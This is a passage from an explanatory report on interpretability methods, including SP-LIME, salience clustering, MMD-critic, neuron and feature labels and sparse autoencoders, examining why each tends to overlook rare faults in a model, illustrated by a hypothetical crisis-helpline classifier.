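The square root reduces the advantage of frequent words without changing their order. In the helpline sample, *I* is 24.5 for "alone" and 1.34 for the phrase, a ratio of about 18. Nineteen new words with the same *I* as the phrase would together add more coverage than "alone". Without the root, it would take 334.

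The coverage rule can also bring in uncommon words. Once the set includes one message with "alone", a second one adds nothing to the score for that word, so the program favours messages with other words. "Alone" may therefore appear less often in the selection than in real traffic. Without this rule, a program that chose the messages with the highest total importance might show the same few common words repeatedly.

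Many other words can still be covered before the phrase. Suppose the program has already covered every other word in the two messages that contain the phrase. Adding either message would raise coverage by 1.34. A message whose one new word occurs in 1 message in 1,000 and shifts the output by only 0.1 would raise it by √2, or 1.41, so the program would choose that message first. If 300 words each have a total score above 1.8 and each explanation shows six words, covering them all takes at least 50 explanations. The phrase can be covered earlier if one of its two messages happens to contain several important new words.

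Computing time is another obstacle, because SP-LIME needs an explanation of every text before it can choose any. For one of the classifiers that Ribeiro and colleagues used, a LIME explanation took almost three seconds on a laptop. At three seconds each, 20,000 messages would take nearly 17 hours and 200,000 would take about a week. Faster computers and parallel processing help, but investigators may still be tempted to save time by using a small sample, which may not contain the phrase.

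Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME on people recruited online with no expertise in machine learning. Participants compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One relied on irrelevant words, such as "Posting" in the message headers, and classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly but only 57.3% of pages from religion websites. The researchers trained the other after removing many of the misleading words, and it scored 88.6% and 69.0% on the same two tests. Participants saw explanations of six documents, each highlighting up to six words, then chose the classifier they expected to perform better in the real world. Each condition had 100 participants. Madsen and colleagues report that 89% chose correctly when SP-LIME selected the documents, compared with 75% when the documents were selected at random and the 50% expected from guessing.

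The model's flaw in this test was common. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts belonged to the "Atheism" class. If documents contain the word at that rate, a random set of six has a 77% chance of including it, compared with 0.06% for the helpline's regional phrase. Other misleading words in the posts gave participants further clues. SP-LIME therefore helped people notice a problem they had a good chance of seeing anyway.

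A larger simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues also used common flaws. They added ten artificial words to product reviews, each appearing in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. They then simulated a user who had to pick the classifier that relied less on those words. SP-LIME beat random selection by the widest margin when the user saw only a few examples. Neither experiment measured how rare a flaw can become before the method stops helping.

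A third experiment gives some evidence that the coverage rule broadens what people see. Over three rounds, participants read explanations of the flawed newsgroup classifier and marked words for removal. They removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME chose the texts and 157 when the choice was random. The classifiers edited with SP-LIME also performed better on the religion websites. The paper doesn't report how common the additional words were.

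### Grouping texts by their explanations

An investigator can also group texts that the model seems to handle in the same way. Ebert and colleagues do this with aggregated input salience, where salience is another name for attribution. For each text, a program makes a vector with one entry for every item in the model's vocabulary. It fills in the scores of the five most important tokens, sets the other entries to zero, and scales the vector to length 1. Texts with similar vectors go in the same group, and the investigator reads the highest-scoring terms in each group.

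Ebert and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover a planted shortcut. They added pairs of artificial words to film reviews so that each pair determined the label, whatever the rest of the review said. They then divided the test reviews that the model had assigned to one class into three groups. One group contained all 227 reviews with the planted pair and no others, but the pair was common, appearing in a fifth of the reviews being sorted.

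They found a natural shortcut in 2,500 film reviews that their model had classified as negative. The largest of five groups, with 71% of the reviews, had "terrible", "horrible" and "boring" among its top terms. A smaller group, with 5%, had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Its reviews contained ratings such as "3 out of 10", which revealed the label. Such ratings appeared in 98% of this group's reviews, but the group held only half of the 245 reviews in the sample that had one. The rest were scattered across the other four groups, and in most of these reviews the attribution method had placed little weight on the digits.

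A much rarer pattern would be harder to find because the grouping method, *k*-means, places *k* centres among the texts to minimize the total squared distance from each text to its nearest centre. Every text counts once in this total. With non-negative scores and lists of length 1, no text can contribute more than 2, so giving the two helpline messages with the regional phrase their own centre would reduce the total by at most 4. Using that centre to reduce the squared distance for 1,000 other messages by 0.01 each would reduce the total by 10. Raising *k* leaves more centres for small groups but also gives the investigator more groups to read.

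Some patterns also disappear when the program makes the lists. Ebert and colleagues point out that their lists ignore word order, so the lists can't show patterns that depend on it. They also can't show patterns that depend on a text's length or a word's position. If the helpline's regional phrase consists of ordinary words in an unusual order, its messages may look like other messages containing those words.

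The smallest pattern Ebert and colleagues describe in detail came from a map of 10,000 Wikipedia comments. It was a tight cluster of non-toxic comments that all began with "redirect talk:", an automatically generated heading. Such comments made up just over 1% of the test data, so the map contained roughly 100 of them. On a map of 10,000 helpline messages, the regional phrase would typically account for a single point.

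The same lists are more useful for rare patterns when the investigator starts with a suspicious text. Ebert and colleagues examined 200 comments that the model had misclassified and found 28 of the errors puzzling. For each of these, they looked up the five most similar training comments with the label the model had wrongly predicted. These comments suggested a reason for the error in 22 of the 28 cases. For example, the model had labeled "fine with me . ck" as toxic, and similar training comments contained swear words that writers had broken up with punctuation, leaving "ck" as a separate piece. Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a good reason is subjective.

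This search needs only a few similar texts, so their share of the whole collection doesn't matter. If a complaint led the helpline's investigator to one misrouted message, the message's nearest neighbours in the training data might well come from the regional archive where the model learned its fault.

### Extracting rules

Rules can be easier to apply to new cases than examples. Madsen and colleagues think it is probably impossible to reduce a neural network to a simple set of rules, so each method they describe covers one aspect of a model. The score a method uses determines how frequency affects it.

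One natural score is fidelity, the share of texts on which the rules give the same output as the model. If a set of rules reproduces the helpline model's decisions perfectly except that it has no rule for the regional phrase, its fidelity is still at least 99.99%. A program that stops adding rules when the improvement becomes negligible would never add one for the phrase, and a reader who saw the score would have little reason to look for a missing rule.

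Frequency has a similar effect on rules for single neurons, the basic units of a network. Madsen and colleagues describe a method by Mu and Andreas that searches for logical combinations of words that predict when a neuron is active. It keeps the rule with the highest intersection over union:

IoU = (texts where the rule holds and the neuron is active) / (texts where either is true)

Suppose a neuron responds to "alone" in 2,000 messages and to the regional phrase in two others. The rule "alone" scores 2,000/2,002, or 0.999, and extending it to "alone or the regional phrase" raises the score to 1. The search builds rules over a fixed number of steps, and it will first add any other extension that fixes more than two errors.

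SEAR, another method in the survey, could do better. It searches for rewordings that preserve a text's meaning but change the model's label, such as replacing "feel" with "empathize". A program rewords individual texts, looks for regularities among the changes that succeed, and keeps the rules that often change the label (those with a high flip rate). SEAR's rules had a higher success rate than rules written by experts.

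For the helpline, such a rule might replace a standard expression of distress with the regional phrase. If 1 message in 100 contains the standard expression, the program could try the replacement on about 200 messages in a sample of 20,000, and the label would change in many of them. This could reveal the fault even if nobody in the sample had used the regional phrase. It would only work if the program that generates the changes could produce the phrase as an equivalent, which is less likely for a regional expression than for a standard one.

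### Prototypes and criticisms

Researchers who explain data through examples have long recognized that typical examples don't represent every case. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, defines prototypes as examples that represent a dataset and criticisms as examples that the prototypes represent badly. Some methods choose prototypes by dividing the data into clusters and taking the text at the centre of each. Others look for a small set that covers the whole dataset. Covering every text requires a prototype near each one, even the isolated ones, and a tight limit on the number of prototypes makes this impossible.

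Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argued that people need both prototypes and criticisms to understand complex data. Their method, MMD-critic, takes its name from maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of examples differ. For *n* texts *x* and *m* prototypes *z*, it is

MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) − (2/*nm*) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) + (1/*m*²) Σ *k*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)

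where *k* is a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for very different ones. Each sum runs over all pairs. The first term doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second rewards prototypes that are similar to many texts, and the third penalizes prototypes that are similar to each other. As *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) explains, the program starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the example that lowers MMD² most. Frequency enters through the second term, since a text from a large group is similar to more of the data.

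To choose criticisms, the program compares how common texts like *x* are in the data with how common they are among the prototypes:

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) − (1/*m*) Σ *k*(*x*, *z*ⱼ)

It then looks for a set *C* of criticisms that maximizes

Σ |*f*(*c*)| + log det *K*

The sum runs over the criticisms in *C*, and *K* is the matrix of similarities between them. The second term, the logarithm of the determinant of *K*, is highest when the criticisms are all very different from one another.

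*f* depends on how frequent a kind of text is as well as how unusual it is, so this part of the formula favours large groups that the prototypes don't represent. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 helpline messages are in a foreign language that no prototype represents. If these messages are almost identical by the chosen measure and unlike all the others, *f* is 1,000/20,000 = 0.05 for each of them. If the two messages with the regional phrase were equally distinctive, *f* would be only 2/20,000 = 0.0001 for each.

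The diversity term has the opposite effect. Two criticisms with a similarity of 0.3 incur a penalty of log(1 − 0.3²), or about −0.09, while two completely different ones incur none. That difference is larger than the 0.05 for belonging to the foreign-language group, so an isolated text can be selected. The diversity term may therefore be what allows truly rare texts to be chosen. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) asked what would happen without this term. The talk also reproduces the paper's results on handwritten digits, where the criticisms clearly included outliers.

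The evidence that criticisms help people is weak. Jitkrittum's slides describe a pilot study by Kim and colleagues in which four men sorted photographs of animals into groups, such as red fox or kit fox, after seeing examples of each. They answered 87.5% of questions correctly with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with random examples and 56% with a much larger set of images. They took longer with prototypes and criticisms (1.37 minutes per question) than with prototypes alone (1.04 minutes). With four participants and large variation between answers, the difference between 87.5% and 75% could easily be chance.

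*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), another study of images, found no such benefit. MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms together scored 50.64, while its prototypes alone scored 53.18. The best score, 57.06, came from a method that selected images by how the model classified them after deliberate distortion. Its prototypes were images that the model still classified correctly after ten steps of distortion, and its criticisms were images that the model misclassified after one step.

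The main limit of MMD-critic for finding faults in a model is that Kim and colleagues designed it to describe data. It treats an example as unusual if it looks different from the others, whatever the model does with it. A helpline message consisting of a pasted shopping list would be an excellent criticism, yet the model might handle it sensibly. A message with the regional phrase may contain 36 ordinary words and only four unfamiliar ones, so it could look much like its neighbours while the model treats it completely differently.

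An investigator could apply MMD-critic to attributions, such as the lists that Ebert and colleagues use, instead of texts. The phrase would then stand out more, because its large score would dominate the list for any message containing it. Messages dominated by other rare words would stand out too, so the program would still need a criterion for choosing this phrase over them. Madsen and colleagues noted in their survey that researchers had proposed very few methods for combining local explanations, and that most worked only on tabular data.

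### Summaries written by language models

A language model can read hundreds of explanations, or records of another model's behaviour, and summarise them in prose. No explicit formula determines what it keeps. In principle this is an advantage, because a user can ask for unusual cases as well as typical ones, but researchers have to measure whether the model gives rare cases enough space.

The closest large test used people's opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on writing summaries for public consultations. In one part, each model summarized 1,000 opinions on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

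The researchers defined minority opinions in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, with a gap of up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. Second, they used a program to find opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race. For these opinions, the average gap was 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers picked the same proportion of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the result.

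The two definitions identified mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. Participants who felt they were in a minority often expressed common views hesitantly, while those with unusual views often didn't realize their views were unusual. An opinion can therefore be overlooked for being vague as well as for being rare.

These gaps are small, and they come from an automatic judge whose scores correlate only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48). The opinions were also far more common than the helpline's regional phrase. On the tariff question, for instance, the program labelled the most unusual tenth of opinions within each stance as outliers. The study shows a consistent tilt against minority views, but we can't infer from it how often a language model would omit a pattern that occurs twice in 20,000 explanations. It also didn't test summaries of model behaviour, where asking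 the writer to look for faults might change what the writer considers worth mentioning.

Summarising more opinions didn't solve the problem. In the study's main comparison, average summary quality improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but was no higher at 300.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) discusses earlier findings that summaries can suppress minority views even when their overall meaning is close to that of the source texts. It also describes an approach in which the language model first extracts the frequency of each opinion and then writes the summary. This can improve larger models' coverage of minority opinions, but smaller models may struggle with the counting.

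Language models show a similar bias toward frequent patterns when they generate text without summarizing a given collection. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared book reviews by people with reviews by language models. Some models and prompts came close to covering the full range of perspectives, but the rarer ones still appeared too seldom. Mentioning a rare view at all is a separate problem from giving it its proper share, and it matters more when the rare view concerns a dangerous fault.

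Long collections may require several rounds of summarizing, each of which can lose a rare pattern. Suppose a language model summarizes the 20,000 helpline explanations in 400 batches of 50, then writes a final report from the 400 summaries. "Alone" appears in about five messages per batch and is missing from only about two batches. The phrase appears once in each of two batches. If each round has a 20% chance of keeping a single odd case, each instance has a 4% chance of reaching the final report, and the chance that at least one does is about 8%. Asking for odd cases in every batch might raise the 20% considerably, but the model would then have to sort through 400 lists of them in the final round.

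If the model under study is a chatbot, an investigator can ask it to describe its own behaviour instead of collecting explanations. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well such descriptions predict what models do. When a model received only a description of a situation, its statement about how it would behave had a correlation of 0.04 with its measured behaviour, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the model its own record in other conditions raised the correlation to 0.19, and showing it the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. The paper concludes that the models have a general theory of how AI systems behave but little knowledge of themselves in particular. Such a description might correctly list habits that most chatbots share, but it would omit a fault unique to one model, however often the fault occurs.

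## Why short descriptions of neurons and features leave out rare uses

Attribution graphs are readable only because each feature in them has a short label, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Investigators have to infer these labels from the texts in which a feature is active, and they label neurons the same way. A neuron is one of the numbers a layer computes. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts features from the activity of many neurons. Some neurons and features have several unrelated uses, and a label of a few words may describe only the strongest one.

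### How a unit gets its label

To describe a neuron or feature, a program runs the model on a large collection of texts, records how active the neuron or feature is at each token, and keeps the texts with the highest activations. A person or a language model then describes what those texts have in common. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) illustrates features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with examples from the 20 texts that activated each feature most. For one feature, the examples all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge.

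The next step is to score the label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a method called simulation. A language model reads the label and a text, then predicts how active the unit will be at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations *p* and the actual activations *a*:

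score = cov(*p*, *a*) / (sd(*p*) × sd(*a*))

Here cov is the covariance and sd is the standard deviation. Researchers still use simulation, which is one of four measures in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026).

Keeping only the top texts discards the weaker activations, which can account for most of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They switched off one neuron at a time and recorded how the model's performance changed on each image. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most, 0.2% of the total, accounted for only 1.5% of its effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a label based on its top images would leave out the animals. The proportions may differ in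 text models, which Oikarinen and Weng didn't test.

The search also can't find a use that never occurs in the collection. Even a complete record of when a unit is active doesn't show how it affects the output. OpenAI's summary of the 2023 work gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause the model to capitalise the next word, or it might help count sentences, and the top texts would look the same in both cases.

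### A label that misses 1% of activations

Suppose one feature of the helpline model is active in 1,000 of 100,000 messages. In 990 of them, the caller asks about opening hours and the activation is 10. In the other 10, the caller uses the regional phrase and the activation is 9, because the model learned from the regional archive that the phrase tends to accompany questions about opening hours. Each point of activation lowers the urgency score by 0.1. This does no harm to questions about opening hours, but it takes 0.9 off the score of anyone who uses the phrase.

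The 20 messages with the highest activations are all about opening hours, and so are the top 990. The label will therefore be "questions about opening hours", and it does well on every standard test:

| Test of the label | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all 100,000 messages | 0.996 |
| Correlation over five top messages and five random ones | 1 in 99.95% of tests |
| Share of messages covered by the label in which the feature is active (precision) | 100% |
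| Share of messages activating the feature that the label covers (recall) | 99% |
| Ablation score over all 100,000 messages | 0.995 |

The last row measures effects on the output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe ablation scoring as the gold standard in Bills and colleagues' work, although its cost meant that they mostly used correlation. A program replaces the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the output changes. It then compares this with the change from replacing every activation with the unit's average:

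ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

In the helpline example, the predicted activations are wrong for only ten messages. Using them changes the urgency scores by a total of 9, while using the average activation changes the scores by a total of about 1,978. The description therefore scores 1 − 9/1,978, or 0.995. A test of the feature's effects can hide a dangerous fault if it averages over ordinary traffic.

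Reading a random sample of the messages that activate the feature would work better. The phrase is in 1% of those messages, compared with 0.01% of all messages, so a 95% chance of seeing it takes 300 messages instead of 30,000. Sampling separately at each level of activation would be even more efficient here, because every message at level 9 contains the phrase, but real features rarely separate their uses so neatly.

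Templeton and colleagues ran such a check on features they had chosen for their straightforward meanings. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each label fitted texts that activated the feature, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). If the sample includes a message with the regional phrase, that message should get a low rating. But doing this thoroughly for a whole model would be expensive. The smallest of their three sparse autoencoders had about a million features, so using 300 texts for each would mean rating more than 300 million texts.

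### The interpretability illusion

Experiments on BERT showed how much a neuron's label depends on the collection of texts searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model and looked at the ten from each source that activated each chosen neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list suggested a clear label unrelated to the others.

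To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set contained top-activating or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-activating sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across the four sources, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. Such a direction has no particular reason to represent a concept, but both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets. The researchers suggest this happens because BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and places each source in its own region. The ten sentences farthest along any direction within one source are then likely to be neighbours with something in common. A coherent list of top texts is therefore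 weak evidence that a unit has a single meaning, or any meaning at all.

An investigator with one source would see one of a neuron's patterns and have no sign of the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several datasets, but combining the results in a single ranking can still hide a pattern. For each neuron, they compared the range of the top ten activations in one source with the range in another, and only 38% of these ranges overlapped. When the ranges don't overlap, the top ten sentences in a combined ranking all come from one source, so the investigator would miss the pattern in the other. Ranking each source separately avoids this, although the helpline's investigator would still need a source that includes callers from the right region.

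### How well the labels predict activation

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI produced the first large set of automatic labels by using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. They reported that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 but the vast majority scored poorly. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), the average score was about 0.15.

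These scores depend on the test texts. Atkinson and Feucht explain that most neurons are seldom active, so a handful of random texts may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, which gave higher scores. The mixture guarantees some strong activations, so it fairly tests whether a label describes a neuron's strongest use, but a rarer, weaker use can enter the test only through the random texts.

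The same preference affected how GPT-4 wrote the labels. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that showing GPT-4 texts that activated the neuron less strongly reduced the scores. Some of those weaker activations were probably noise, but others may have been separate uses of the neuron. A developer trying to raise the average score would have had reason to leave out both.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the best of these labels more directly, using a random sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put them in sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large corpus for texts in which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label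 covered them.

The labels' average precision was 0.64, so the neurons were inactive in more than a third of the cases the labels covered. Their average recall was 0.50, so the labels left out half of the cases in which the neurons were active. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

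Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak, so some of the missed cases may have had little effect on the model. The labels did contain information, since the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.56 to zero when the researchers paired them with random neurons. But labels with higher simulation scores weren't more accurate. The correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1, though all the labels tested had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations.

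They also explain how a bad label can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test uses five top-activating texts, which all contain "2000", and five random texts. If 1 text in 10,000 contains "2001", 99.95% of tests will miss the error. This label is too broad and the helpline label is too narrow, but the test usually misses both errors because it rarely includes the texts that would reveal them. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem for broad labels by constructing the test texts from the label, so that about half of them would contain "2001". That doesn't work for a narrow label, because nothing in "questions about opening hours" would lead anyone to write a sentence with the regional phrase.

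Many evaluations still use only the strongest activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises most existing studies for this, because they don't check whether a label also describes weaker activations or whether every text that fits the label activates the unit.

### What a unit does when it is active

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers as their labels implied. They replaced a neuron's activation on one prompt, such as "The year after 2023 is", with its activation on another and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that individual neurons carried the concepts in their labels. One possible reason is that the model spreads each concept over many neurons.

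Sparse autoencoder features may be better units for this purpose. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) worked out what features do from the model's weights, without using any texts. They multiplied each feature's output vector by the matrix that converts activations into token scores, which gives the tokens that the feature makes more likely. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of "cold" and "freezing". They then disabled some of these features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, disabling them changed the score of the associated token more than disabling a similar feature without a coherent group.

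A related calculation estimates which input tokens would activate a feature. Because it doesn't depend on how often those tokens occur, it could reveal a rare trigger that no collection of text contains. But it evaluates tokens one at a time, so it would probably miss a four-word phrase whose meaning depends on the combination. In Llama-3.1-8B, it also identified very few coherent groups of tokens after the first third of the layers.

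### Testing labels on constructed texts

An investigator who suspects that a label is incomplete can write texts to test it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They consider selected activating texts alone to be weak evidence for a label, and correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples to be moderate evidence. For stronger evidence, they require counterexamples and hard negatives, which are texts that resemble what the label describes but don't fit it.

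The helpline label could meet this standard and still omit the regional phrase. Hard negatives might be questions about the helpline's address or its holiday staffing, and the feature would be inactive on all of them. They could reveal a missing use similar to the one in the label, such as questions about bus timetables, but they would probably not include the regional phrase, which has no obvious connection to opening hours. Unseen positives would help if the investigator took them from messages that activate the feature, but a sample of 20 would have only an 18% chance of including the phrase.

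Language models can now run these tests themselves. OpenAI found in 2023 that asking GPT-4 for counterexamples and revising the labels improved the scores. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that repeats this process. The agent starts with one or more candidate labels and, for each, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs the texts through the model, scores the label on seven measures, and proposes revisions to fix the label's weaknesses. If labels with different meanings score about equally well, the agent reports that the feature has several uses.

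One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature responded to informal French, which the label didn't mention. The agent couldn't determine whether another feature responded to code or equations, or to technical scientific writing, so it reported both.

The overall win rates alone don't show that revision improved the labels. A revised label beat the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the loop, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which labeled only 60 features. The agent could make up to four revisions, and a win by any of them counted. If all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time.

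Constructed tests can check a rare use as easily as a common one, but only once someone has proposed it. The agent normally gets its first ideas from top-activating texts and its later ones from failed predictions. The label "questions about opening hours" would pass all 24 tests, so the agent would have no failed prediction to investigate.

A similar problem can arise when a language model writes examples of a use that somebody has already identified. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature related to the word "stop". A language model might write only texts where "stop" follows "don't" and leave out those where it follows "won't".

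### Features with hidden second meanings

Recent work on sparse autoencoders has tried to measure how often labels are incomplete. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a feature that activates on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither. The incomplete label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because it correctly predicts that the feature will be inactive on the whole test set. Any other label for something absent from the test set would score just as well.

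Zhang and Wang's alternative tests a feature's label by ranking. It divides texts into three groups according to whether the feature's activation is low, medium or high. A language model then sees one text from each group and ranks the three by activation, using only the label. Zhang and Wang compared correct labels for 80 artificial features with labels that reversed the high and medium activations. The ranking method scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. Predicting activations on a fixed scale, as simulation does, did so for 67, and methods that only predict whether a feature is active did so for at most 22.

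Zhang and Wang then applied the method to more than 28,000 features from over 600 sparse autoencoders. They were especially interested in dominant features, which account for the largest average share of a model's total feature activation. The language model ranked all three texts correctly in 61.8% of questions for the most dominant quarter of features, compared with 64.1% for the rest. Random guessing would succeed in 16.7%. The gap is small, but it occurred in about 65% of the autoencoders and persisted when the researchers allowed longer labels. Labels therefore seem to leave out meanings slightly more often for the features that investigators are most likely to encounter.

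A wrong ranking shows that the label leaves something out but doesn't identify what, and a rare use may not produce a wrong ranking. In the helpline example, suppose activations for opening-hours questions vary a little but always stay above 9. Messages with the regional phrase then belong to the low group. If each group holds a third of the active messages, they make up about 3% of that group. When one appears in a ranking question, a language model given only the label "questions about opening hours" will correctly rank it last, so the result counts in favour of the label.

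The agent would be much more likely to find the feature's second meaning if it started with a misrouted message from a complaint. It could list the features active in that message, notice one that supposedly represents questions about opening hours, and delete words until that feature stopped activating. It could then confirm the second meaning by testing a few new messages that contain the regional phrase.

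## Why learned feature dictionaries omit rare concepts

Listing the features active in a misrouted message helps only if one of them responds to the regional phrase. A sparse autoencoder learns a limited number of these features from a collection of texts. A concept that is rare in those texts may not get its own feature, even if the model represents it well.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

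At each token, a layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, the activation *x*. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Many researchers think that models fit far more concepts than that into one list by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. Its first half, the encoder, calculates how active each feature is:

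*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions *d*ᵢ of the active features:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Each direction has length 1, and the complete list of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights (*w*, *c*, *d* and *b*) to minimize the average, over many tokens, of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *k* Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second, scaled by the constant *k*, penalizes activity so that only a few features are active at once. In the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the average token activated fewer than 300 features out of a million or more. TopK, a common variant, replaces the penalty with a fixed number of active features per token.

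A feature lowers the dictionary's training loss only by how much it helps to rebuild the model's activations, averaged over the training texts. The loss doesn't include the model's output, so a concept that changes the output in a dangerous way has no advantage over a trivial one.

### What a dictionary entry is worth

A simplified calculation shows how strongly the loss favours common concepts. Suppose a concept occurs at a fraction *r* of tokens, where it adds its direction to the activation with strength *a*, and never overlaps with other concepts. If the dictionary has no entry for it, the error at each of those tokens is *a*². If the dictionary has an entry with activity *f*, the loss there is

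(*a* − *f*)² + *k* *f*

This is lowest when *f* = *a* − *k*/2, provided that *a* is greater than *k*/2. Substituting this value gives a loss of *ka* − *k*²/4. The entry therefore saves *a*² − *ka* + *k*²/4 at each token where the concept occurs, and its worth over all tokens is

*r* (*a* − *k*/2)²

If *k* is 0.5, a concept with strength 1 that occurs at 1 token in 1,000 is worth 0.00056, and a concept with strength 3 that occurs at 1 token in 10 million is worth 0.00000076. The common concept is worth about 740 times as much, although the rare one is three times as strong. The rare concept would need a strength of about 75 to be worth as much as the common one.

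An entry for the rare concept still lowers the loss slightly, so an unlimited dictionary would eventually include it. A real dictionary has a fixed size, so including the rare concept can mean leaving out a finer distinction among common ones. Suppose the common concept has two equally frequent variants, each differing from their average by 0.3 in its own direction. Replacing the single entry with one for each variant lowers the loss by about 0.000068, 90 times as much as adding the rare concept would. Larger dictionaries do split concepts this way. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest.

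At this value of *k*, a concept with a strength below 0.25 isn't worth a dictionary entry, however often it occurs. If later layers respond sharply to such a weak activation, the dictionary will omit something that matters to the output.

### Why rare features also take longer to learn

Even when a dictionary has room for a rare concept, training may stop before the concept's entry is accurate. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training signal for a feature's direction is an average over all inputs. For an isolated feature, that signal is proportional to how often the feature is active. If two features start with the same error, and one occurs at 1 token in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 10 million, each training step initially corrects the second one ten-thousandth as much as the first.

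Vafaii and colleagues prove a more general version for a dictionary of *K* features in which the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α. With plain gradient descent, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least *K*^α times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same proportion. For 16,384 features and α = 1, that is a factor of at least 16,384. Most developers use the Adam optimizer, which rescales the updates. In a simplified analysis of Adam, the lower bound falls to the square root of that factor, or 128.

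Vafaii and colleagues propose a method, BeFOND, that corrects for frequency by rescaling the updates. It does this using a maintained estimate of how often each feature is active, alone and together with others. If these estimates match the true values and the feature activities stay fixed, every part of the dictionary is learned at the same rate. In a test on synthetic data with 16,384 known features and a dictionary of the same size, BeFOND detected the least frequent quarter of the features better than any of the methods they compared it with.

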